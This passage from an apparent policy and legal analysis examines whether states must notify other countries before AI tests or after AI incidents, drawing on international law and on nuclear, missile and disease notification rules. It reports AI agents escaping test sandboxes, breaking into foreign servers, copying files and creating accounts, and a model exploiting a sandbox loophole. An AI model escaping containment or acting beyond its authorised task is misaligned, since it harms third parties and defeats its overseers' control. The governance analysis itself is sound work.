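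Critics doubt that the deterrence would work. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had needed considerably less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. He adds that a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it, that many laboratories would need watching, and that spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and that one of them may not have heard of it.

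*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also suggests that a state facing a superintelligent rival would be less helpless, and less desperate to strike early, than the theory assumes, because an attempt to disable that state's nuclear arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures can turn this impulse into deterrence.

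Other strategists want less reliance on sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) also proposes deterring conflict through resilience, without disrupting American progress. Notices would be safer to send under either approach, because the recipient would not be looking for a target.

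### A simple model of the choice

A short calculation shows why a government might accept one kind of notice and refuse the other. Suppose it informs when

(chance of spillover × harm avoided by warning) + (chance of being caught × penalty for silence) > cost of lost secrecy.

Spillover means that the test affects another state. The penalty includes sanctions, embarrassment and the loss of notices from other states. Every number in the table is hypothetical, and harm, penalty and cost use the same arbitrary unit.

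| | Prior notification | Incident notification |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of spillover | 2% | 100%, because it has happened |
| Harm avoided by warning | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of being caught | 10% | 30% |
| Penalty for silence | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of lost secrecy | 20 | 15 |
| Value of informing | 1 + 4 = 5 | 100 + 12 = 112 |
| Does the state inform? | No | Yes |

Notice before a test prevents less harm than notice after an incident because the sender can't say which computers are at risk. A state that fails to give notice is more likely to be caught after an incident because the victim may find traces.

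For prior notification, a modest change to any one number would not alter the state's decision. The chance of spillover alone would have to exceed 32%, and a developer that expected its agents to escape that often should fix the sandbox instead of sending a warning. Or the harm avoided would have to exceed 800, sixteen times the figure in the table, which might describe a test with catastrophic potential. Or the chance of being caught would have to rise above 47.5%, or the loss from reduced secrecy fall below 5. Two smaller changes together are more realistic. If a very short notice cuts the loss from reduced secrecy to 8 and better monitoring doubles the chance of being caught to 20%, informing is worth 1 + 8 = 9, which is more than the loss, so the state sends the notice.

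How much a state stands to lose by informing others depends partly on what it believes. In a formal model of the race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work), RAND assumes that states weigh the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. A government that expects a huge benefit from being first will value secrecy very highly, and short notices won't change its mind.

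The weak point of incident notification is that the state of origin may give little weight to harm abroad. The figure of 100 includes all the harm that a warning would prevent there. If the state cares about only a tenth of it, informing is worth 10 + 12 = 22, still more than the 15 it loses by informing. If the chance of being caught also falls to 10%, the total drops to 14 and the government keeps quiet. The Medicare breach, which Services Australia had not noticed, resembled that case. Monitoring public sources may slightly raise the chance of being caught. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that such monitoring can provide meaningful early warning but cannot substitute for regulators' access.

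Delay further weakens the incentive to inform. Suppose the developer finds the breach so late that a warning can prevent only 10 units of harm, of which the state of origin counts one. With the original 30% chance of being caught, informing is worth only 1 + 12 = 13 to the state, so it stays silent. A rule that punished late notice as heavily as silence would give that state no reason to come forward. Drafters could set a lower penalty for lateness, or reduce what a state loses by informing by stating that notice is not an admission of liability.

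In the model, a duty can also lead a government to inform others when goodwill isn't enough. Without a duty, a state that stays silent breaks no promise, so the penalty for being caught might be only 10. If the state counts a tenth of the foreign harm, informing is worth 13 to it (10 for the harm and 3 for the expected penalty), less than the 15 it loses by informing. A duty that raises the penalty to 40 raises the expected penalty to 12 and the total to 22, so the government informs. This works only if the state of origin knows about the incident.

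### What governments and researchers want

Washington and Beijing have announced a channel for AI incident alerts, but neither government's announcement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), requires anyone to use it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim of the wider dialogue on 10 November was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, which is different from announcing individual tests. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

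China's position is also mixed. The Straits Times reported that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke writes that Beijing has called some warnings about AI "fearmongering", and quotes Eric Xu of Huawei, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. But she also notes that, according to the American firm Frontier Security, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Sun thinks an alert system could begin without strategic trust, because the two sides need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities.

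Smaller states would gain little from a channel between the two largest powers. If an American agent enters an Australian server, a message from Washington to Beijing may prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not secure the server. The Australian prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay comes close to a demand for incident notices. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the United States and China could easily set up a notification mechanism. He questioned whether they would use it effectively and expected it to do little to reduce their competition.

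The researchers Elmgren and Koh favour a narrow, voluntary channel between the United States and China, with no enforceable commitments. They argue that having few parties keeps coordination simple, and they worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, add that such arrangements last when officials meet regularly, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on than a fixed rule, but a government that keeps quiet does not violate it. Ruhl suggested in 2024 that an agreement could cover more, including advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI.

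Scher and colleagues want governments to stop dangerous development, and a duty to inform would fall far short of that. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If a system could permanently take power away from humanity, timely notice from the state that built it would be of very little use to other governments. They concede that the United States would lose its lead under the halt they propose, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the halt lacks political support today. A government that agrees with them could still accept a duty to inform in the meantime, for accidents small enough for the victims to recover from.

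## What international law already requires

International law probably obliges State A to warn State B once State A knows that a danger on its territory threatens people in State B. It is much less clear whether State A must notify State B before an AI test, or after an intrusion in which AI agents only copied files. No international court has ruled on an AI test, so lawyers must argue from rules that states and judges made for mines, rivers and factories.

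The International Law Commission's 2001 articles contain the most detailed of these rules, but they are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the commission's special rapporteur (the member who leads the drafting) when it finished the articles, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them. In July 2015, the commission's page on the UN website, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), listed no treaty based on them. An article therefore binds a state only where it restates custom, a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

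### The three-day test under the 2001 articles

If the articles did bind State A, they would cover the test only if it carried a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". That risk depends on both how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. A high chance of significant harm qualifies, and so does a low chance of disastrous harm, but a very low chance of merely significant harm does not. The International Law Commission explains that "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect, for example on health, industry or property, that can be measured objectively.

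A test with a 2% chance that the model escapes but reaches only one supplier's server might well fall outside this definition. The same 2% would probably be enough to meet it if the model could shut down hospitals across a country. The articles judge risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so the company's belief that the network was sealed is not decisive. Such an observer would trust a sandbox less after the breaches of 2026. An activity can also become risky after it has begun. The commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new knowledge may reveal an existing weakness. This is much like a developer reading about a flaw in the software around its own sandbox.

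Before authorising a risky activity, State A must have an assessment of the harm it could cause abroad. The company can carry out the assessment, but the International Law Commission presumes that the government will name an authority to evaluate it and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The Commission's articles leave most of the assessment's contents to domestic law. For the three-day test, a useful assessment would cover what the model can do with its safeguards off, what the practice network connects to, and what the agents could reach if the seal failed.

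If this assessment indicates a risk, State A must notify the states likely to be affected in advance and send them the technical information on which the assessment is based, including the analysis and the raw data. The drafters had in mind a plant near a border, with one or two neighbours downwind. State A could not have singled out State B as likely to be affected by its AI test, so it would have had to notify either nearly every country or none. For information that might affect many states, the commentary suggests going through an international organisation, but no organisation has that job for AI tests.

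If State B did receive a notice, it could ask for consultations. The articles list factors the two governments should weigh, including the degree of risk, the importance of the activity to State A, the cost of prevention, other ways of doing the same work, and the standards State B applies at home. State B might ask why the agents need any route to the internet when the company could copy the software packages they use onto the practice network. Its case would be weaker if its own laboratories ran the same tests with an open connection.

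The articles also let State B respond if it learns of a risky activity in State A without receiving notice. It may ask State A to reconsider whether it owes notice, but it must have reasonable grounds and document them. The International Law Commission wanted more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If State A still thinks that it owes no notice, it must give documented reasons within a reasonable time, and State B can then insist on prompt consultations. During the consultations, if State B asks, State A must take feasible precautions and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. A three-day test would be over before State B could prepare its request. The procedure would be more useful if State B learned of a series of tests or a training run that lasts for months.

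According to the commentary, the exception for national security and industrial secrets is narrow, but domestic law normally decides what counts as an industrial secret. A government wanting to protect its AI companies could define the term very broadly, though it would still have to say what type and extent of harm State B might suffer.

On the third day, the rule on emergencies would apply. State A would have to notify State B "by the most expeditious means" at its disposal, which suggests a telephone call rather than a diplomatic note. It would also have to pass on all relevant and available information, including the server's address, the times of the intrusion and the name of the account the agents created. The articles also require State A to have a contingency plan ready, and according to the commentary, states would need national contact points for early warnings.

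The emergency rule could leave out some AI incidents because it covers only emergencies that concern "an activity within the scope of the present articles". According to the commentary, harm alone does not prove that an activity was risky. If an agent breaks into a foreign server during an ordinary research task, as in the Medicare case, State A could argue that the rule does not apply because the task never carried the necessary risk. A new agreement could avoid this by requiring states to give notice whenever such an incident occurs, regardless of how risky the task seemed beforehand.

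### Whether damage done through a network counts

The hardest condition for State B to meet is that the activity must cause harm through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission added these words to keep its subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates may hurt neighbouring countries, but the articles don't require it to notify them. The best argument for covering an escaped agent is that it has little in common with such policies. The commission also wrote that it could not forecast all the possible future forms of transboundary harm.

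But the commentary also requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality. Its example is a weapons stockpile. The articles apply if the stockpile explodes, because the explosion results from the properties of the material, but not if the owner later uses the weapons in a war, because storing weapons does not entail using them.

An escaped agent fits neither half of the example well. Its escape is a mishap, like the explosion, but the damage comes from the instructions it sends rather than from heat, pressure or chemistry. State B could reply that every instruction is an electrical signal and every stored file a physical state of a disk. But that argument would also cover bank transfers, which travel as electrical signals too, and the commission plainly didn't mean to regulate monetary policy.

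Looking at the effects in State B makes more sense. The articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. If agents switch off ventilators and patients die, the deaths easily fit that definition, and a tribunal might accept that they were a physical consequence of the test. If the agents wipe a server and the owner has to replace it, State B has a fair argument that this is harm to property. In the three-day test, the agents only copied files and created an account, so the articles probably do not apply. That could change if someone used the stolen credentials a week later to stop deliveries of medicine, though State A would then argue that a criminal, not the test, caused the harm.

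State B would face the same problem under the International Law Commission's 2006 draft principles on compensation, because the commission worked from the understanding that they should have the same scope as its 2001 articles. A treaty on AI would do better to leave out the word "physical" and count unauthorised access to a computer system as harm.

### Which duties to inform are binding

The oldest of the leading cases is also the most helpful to State B. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to its summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The judges did not find out who had laid the mines, but they ruled against Albania because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

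IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) gives the passage that later lawyers have relied on. The court held that Albania had to notify shipping in general of the minefield and warn the approaching warships of the immediate danger. It derived these duties from "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states, rather than from a wartime treaty. If the mines had been laid only the night before, the court added, a general notice might have come too late, but Albania could still have warned the ships it saw coming. Similarly, State A might be unable to warn the world before a test but still be able to warn State B on the third day.

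The judgment is useful to State B because it doesn't concern the environment or depend on a treaty. But it depended on what Albania knew, and in the three-day test, State A's government knows nothing until the company reports. Pemmaraju describes how the drafters of the 2001 articles struggled with this problem. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, then the special rapporteur, proposed that a state should have obligations only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary. That did not satisfy many developing countries, which had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where an American company controlled the plant. A country that rents out data centres to foreign AI developers could make the same complaint today.

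The 1992 Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference on environment and development, contains two broader duties. Under Principle 18, states should immediately notify other states of natural disasters and other emergencies likely to cause sudden harm to those states' environment. Under Principle 19, they should give "prior and timely notification" of activities that may significantly harm the environment across a border, and then consult early and in good faith. The declaration is not itself binding, and both principles concern environmental harm, so they do not cover harm to a hospital supplier's files.

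In its 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river the countries share without first informing their joint river commission, as a 1975 treaty required. The court did not find that the mills had caused unlawful pollution. It considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy and ordered neither compensation nor the removal of the mill already running. The duty to inform came from the treaty, but the court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may do significant harm across a border.

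In 2015 the same court based a duty to notify on customary law, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A state that plans an activity must first find out whether it risks significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other state in good faith, where this is necessary to decide on precautions. Nicaragua's dredging of a border river posed no such risk, so Nicaragua owed Costa Rica no notice under this rule. Costa Rica breached its obligations by building a road along the river without a proper assessment. The court declined to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua, because there was no assessment to trigger that duty.

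That last step could weaken a duty to inform other states about AI. A government that never assesses its companies' tests would break the duty to assess, but a court might not also rule that it should have warned anyone. The table shows how firmly each rule binds states.

| Rule | Main authority | Status today |
|---|---|---|
| Warn others of a known danger to people | Corfu Channel | Binding custom, though the court had only mines and ships before it |
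| Assess a planned activity that may do significant harm abroad | Pulp Mills; Costa Rica and Nicaragua | Binding custom for harm to the environment |
| Notify and consult before the activity starts | Costa Rica and Nicaragua; Rio Principle 19 | Binding custom for harm to the environment, once an assessment confirms the risk |
| Notify at once in an emergency | Rio Principle 18; the 2001 articles | Well established for environmental emergencies, according to the International Law Commission; unsettled for others |
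| Wait up to six months for a reply, suspend on request, accept a fact-finding commission | The 2001 articles | A proposal, unless a treaty says the same |

### Due diligence in cyberspace

Due diligence could fill part of the gap, because it concerns the care a state takes and does not depend on a list of dangerous activities. The International Law Commission traces the standard to the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration between the United States and Britain. Britain argued that a state owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The tribunal seemed to prefer the American standard, under which care grows with the danger, and it criticised Britain for overlooking a state's duty to amend inadequate laws. A government therefore could not use its lack of a law on reporting AI incidents as an excuse. In its commentary, the Commission also expects states to keep up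 with technological change and expects more of rich states than of poor ones. States have occasionally admitted falling short, as Switzerland did in 1986, when it acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry after an accident at the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine.

Governments disagree about whether any of this binds them when the harm travels through a computer network. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, says that it does. A state must not, it says, allow its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Estonia have also said that due diligence applies online. Even under the manual, however, due diligence does not oblige a state to monitor its networks in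 advance, so State A might owe nothing until somebody told it about the intrusion.

The United States, where most of the developers in the 2026 incidents have their headquarters, is among the doubters. In a 2021 UN collection of national positions, it wrote that it had not identified enough state practice, or enough evidence that states felt legally obliged, to treat due diligence as a general obligation under international law. Britain has said that practice does not yet support a specific rule for cyberspace, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. The doubters point out that in 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed only on a voluntary norm that states "should not" knowingly allow such use of their territory. They question why states would call the norm voluntary if the law already required it.

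Supporters answer that existing customary rules also apply to new technologies. The Corfu Channel judgment refers to acts contrary to the rights of other states without specifying the means, so it could cover software as well as mines. This view seems better when a government knows about the danger, since it would be odd if a state had to warn of a mine it had found but could keep quiet about stolen hospital passwords. Still, the United States' objection carries particular weight, because custom depends on what states do and accept, and few states have more practice in this field.

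When only the victim can prevent further harm, reasonable care should include telling the victim's government as well as stopping the intrusion, though no international court has said so about a computer network. In the three-day test, State A could say that it complied with the duty because the company cuts the connection on the third day. But by then the agents have copied files and created an account in State B that only the supplier can close.

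### Arguments from the survival of humanity

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it may threaten human survival. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think the principle exists for exactly the kind of disagreement scientists have about whether advanced AI poses such a threat. The principle began in environmental law, but treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and a trade agreement on food safety also reflect it. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it now extends to any uncertain risk to human existence.

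They then argue that the precautionary principle creates a duty to act. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence and held that a state may not ignore "plausible indications of potential risks". The argument also relies on human rights law. Nearly all states recognise the right to life, which obliges them to protect people as well as not to kill them. Together, this right and the precautionary principle would require governments to regulate AI before anyone has proved that it could end human life.

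Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars apply it only to the environment, and others say that it permits states to regulate but does not require them to. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice refused to let a precautionary approach reverse the burden of proof, so State B would still have to prove its case. Other critics say that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risks speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts it for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability.

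Their argument comes closest to a duty to notify in the *MOX Plant* case of 2001. Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about its risks. The case is a useful precedent for telling a worried neighbour about a dangerous project, but the order was provisional, it rested on a treaty about the sea, and both states already knew about the plant. An argument from human extinction would also apply only to tests that could be catastrophic, and the three-day test is not one of them. At most, the theory supports some exchange of information about the most dangerous tests, plus the domestic rules a government would need in order to learn of them.

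An earlier paper, Castel and Castel's *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), proposes more ambitious institutions but offers even less on notices. Under its proposal, all UN members would develop superintelligence together, much as groups of states built the International Space Station. The law would treat superintelligence as the common heritage of mankind, a status that the law of the sea gives to the deep seabed. Public bodies and companies would need a licence and would work under an international authority.

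Such an authority would presumably learn of tests from its licence holders, so governments might have less need to notify each other. But Castel and Castel were proposing new law, and their proposal did not include a duty to notify. They also doubted that states could enforce a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, because almost any computer engineer with a personal computer could work on such weapons in secret. The largest models now need data centres that are much harder to hide, though a small team can still test a finished model in secret.

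### What an affected state could claim today

State B's best claim would be that State A's government knew of the intrusion and failed to warn State B. If the company reported on the third day and the government waited a month, State B could rely on Corfu Channel. If the government never knew, State B would have to argue that a diligent government would have required the company to report, and the disagreement about cyberspace would become central. State B would have an easier case if a public body had run the test, because a state is directly responsible for the acts of its own agencies. State B could then complain about the intrusion as well as the failure to warn, though governments also disagree about when an intrusion into a computer violates sovereignty.

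Failure to give notice might not by itself entitle the affected state to compensation. Pemmaraju records that, under an early outline of the articles, failure to take a required step would "not in itself give rise to any right of action". Barbosa proposed deleting that sentence, but made clear that the affected state could seek redress only if the failure caused harm. *Pulp Mills* shows that a court can declare a breach of a duty to inform without finding any damage, at least under a treaty. To get compensation, State B would have to show what an earlier warning would have prevented. A notice on the third day could not have stopped the copying on the second, so State B could claim only for later misuse of the files or the account.

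Proof would be difficult, since the logs are in State A. In Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely on inferences because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence lay, but it did not presume that Albania knew about the mines. The headnote to the court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) refers to "indirect evidence". The victim also may not collect evidence from the other state's territory without permission. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure proof. The International Court of Justice (1949) rejected the defence of self-help and declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. State B would take a similar legal risk if it broke into the company's computers to copy the logs.

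Finding a court is harder still, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. Some states accept its jurisdiction in advance, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s and China has none in force. Britain first took the Corfu Channel incident to the UN Security Council, where today the United States and China could each veto a resolution. Under the 2001 articles, if the two states could not agree within six months on how to settle the dispute, either could demand an impartial fact-finding commission. Such a commission would be well suited to a dispute over logs, but State A would first have to agree to be bound by that rule. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion without either state's consent. The opinion would not bind State A, but it could settle much of the argument about what the law requires.

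Druzin and colleagues recommend human rights bodies because many can already hear complaints. These bodies could help people harmed by State A's silence, but most of those people would live in State B. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hold other European states answerable to young people in Portugal for the effects of their greenhouse gas emissions. Victims of a foreign AI test would probably face the same objection.

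The most practical remedy may be for the hospital supplier itself to sue the company in State A's courts. The 2001 articles say that State A should give foreign victims access to its courts without discrimination, and many countries do so anyway. A lawsuit could get the supplier compensation and perhaps the logs, but the supplier could sue only after learning whose agents had been in its server.

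## What older notification rules show

General international law gives State B some arguments, but it doesn't set a deadline in hours or name an office to call. Governments have settled these details for nuclear accidents, missile launches, disease outbreaks and military exercises. The nuclear and disease rules require states to report incidents, while the missile and exercise rules require them to give notice in advance. Under each set of rules, states have since kept quiet or arranged an activity so that they owed less notice.

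### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other state. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The plant's managers first suspected a leak there, but other Swedish stations also had high readings, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow whether there had been an accident and got no confirmation. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader announced the accident in a few sentences.

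Five months after the explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The full text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), defines broadly when notice is required. A state must give it if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". This applies whether the government or a company runs the plant.

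The state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must also notify the IAEA itself. The first message need only give the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly send whatever details it has of the cause, the likely spread, the weather and any protective measures, with updates at intervals. Because the cause may be "assumed or established", a government can't wait until its investigation is complete. Under this rule, wanting to understand more of the facts would not have excused OpenAI's delay in telling the Australians.

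Each party must also keep a contact point available at all times, and the IAEA maintains a list of these contacts. The Convention does not provide for inspections, and in practice other countries do most of the checking with radiation monitors. A dispute that lasts a year can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

The Convention does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Its list of covered facilities includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which would cover a reactor on a warship, but the list does not mention nuclear weapons. States "may" give notice of accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they intend to report weapons accidents.

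The United States and the Soviet Union had already promised each other more in a 1971 agreement. It requires immediate notice of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a nuclear detonation, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a Pacific Forum study by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026). The word "unexplained" would be useful in an AI agreement, since a government may know that an agent has escaped well before it knows why.

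Chernobyl prompted the Convention, and a later release tested it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in a 2019 paper that it had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident. Levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the release fell short of the Convention's trigger for notification. Monitoring was enough to detect the release and roughly locate its source, but not to make any state admit to it.

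### Missile launches

A test of a long-range missile can look like the start of an attack for the first few minutes, and the other side has very little time to tell the difference. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce such launches in advance. The *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (U.S. Department of State, 1988) covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The country planning the launch must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact at least 24 hours ahead. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two countries had agreed in 1987 to set up in their capitals.

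The agreement allows some secrecy. For a launch from a submarine, the sender has to name only a sea or bay, or one quarter of an ocean, and it can draw the impact area as large as it likes. A notice is valid for four days, and the sender doesn't have to report a cancellation or a short postponement.

The agreement does not allow either side to inspect the other, but both have satellites and radars that detect launches. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988, although much of the compliance record is confidential. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces.

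In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it sent the message about half an hour before the launch, and that it was not required to give notice because of the missile's shorter range. The notice did not protect Dnipro, but it reduced the risk that Washington would misread the launch.

A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the announcement had not reached the radar crew.

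The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extends launch notices to 145 states and adds rockets that carry satellites. According to the text in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Key documents about the HCoC*, a notice should include the general class of the missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Each year, members also declare how many missiles and rockets they launched the year before, and other members can compare that number with the notices they received. Observers can visit a launch site only by invitation. The code is not legally binding. The consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out that the code has no clear deadline for notices and no firm definition of the missiles it covers.

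Compliance has been uneven. Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 but suspended them in 2008. One of its complaints was that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending notices in June 2010, partly to persuade Russia to resume.

China has never joined. On 6 July 2026 it fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific, where it landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received advance notice, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and lacked detail. On 11 August, 41 states called for at least 24 hours' notice. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that its goodwill in giving notice "should not be hijacked by geopolitical calculations", as Gokce (2026) reports in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice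 for ballistic missile, space launches*. China has had a formal agreement with Russia since 2009 on launches in each other's direction. It treats notice to everyone else as a favour, so other governments can only complain when the notice is poor. Notices through the new US-China channel for AI incidents could also become favours if neither side accepts a duty to send them.

In June 2000 the United States and Russia also agreed to something more ambitious, a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the governments disagreed about missile defence, funding, liability and taxes. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, narrow agreements last and that intrusive ones often fail, and they think agreements between two states do best. There is good evidence for keeping an agreement narrow but weaker evidence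 for limiting it to two states, since the nuclear convention has lasted forty years with well over a hundred parties. India and Pakistan have a narrow two-state agreement, and each accuses the other of missing notices.

### India's accidental launch

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force detected it over India at 6:43 p.m., and it turned towards Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu seven minutes later, according to a military spokesman quoted in South Asia Times' *Indian accidental missile launch into Pakistan*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* calls this almost certainly the first time one nuclear-armed state had accidentally launched a missile at another. India took 48 hours to confirm the launch, and by then Pakistan had already announced it and India had not used the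 hotlines between the two countries.

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on missile tests in October 2005. Its text, in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing Of Ballistic Missiles* (2012), requires each side to give at least three days' notice, through the foreign ministries and embassies, before a five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The agreement did not apply when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan, although Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, writes that India took 48 hours to acknowledge the launch "despite" the agreement. The agreement covers only ballistic missiles, and a BrahMos is a cruise missile, which is under power for its whole flight. The agreement also does not require a warning after an accident.

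The two governments deliberately left cruise missiles out of the agreement. A Pakistani embassy official told Arms Control Today in 2005 that the agreement's limits reflected mutual reservations, and that both sides hoped to move gradually towards more comprehensive commitments. The governments had not extended the agreement to cruise missiles by 2022.

Other agreements came closer to covering the accident. Under a 1991 agreement on airspace, which Bukhari and Javed quote in *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, a side that strays across the border by mistake must investigate promptly and inform the other air force of the results "without delay". But the agreement doesn't require a warning while the missile is in the air or just after it lands. A 2007 agreement covers accidents related to nuclear weapons, but India could say this did not include an unarmed missile.

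Pakistan demanded a joint investigation. Kadidal reports in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* that India held its own, blamed human error and dismissed three air force officers. A year after the launch, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India’s irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023) that India had neither agreed to a joint investigation nor shared its findings. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell proposes adding cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement and drawing up a similar protocol for immediate notice of accidental launches.

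An AI agreement that required only advance notice of hacking tests would have the same gaps. It would not have covered the Medicare breach, and it would not require anyone to send a warning after an escape.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are the closest of these rules to what an AI incident would need, because they require a state to report an event before anyone knows its cause. The current version dates from 2005 and binds nearly every country. Officials who learn of an unusual outbreak work through four questions:

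1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

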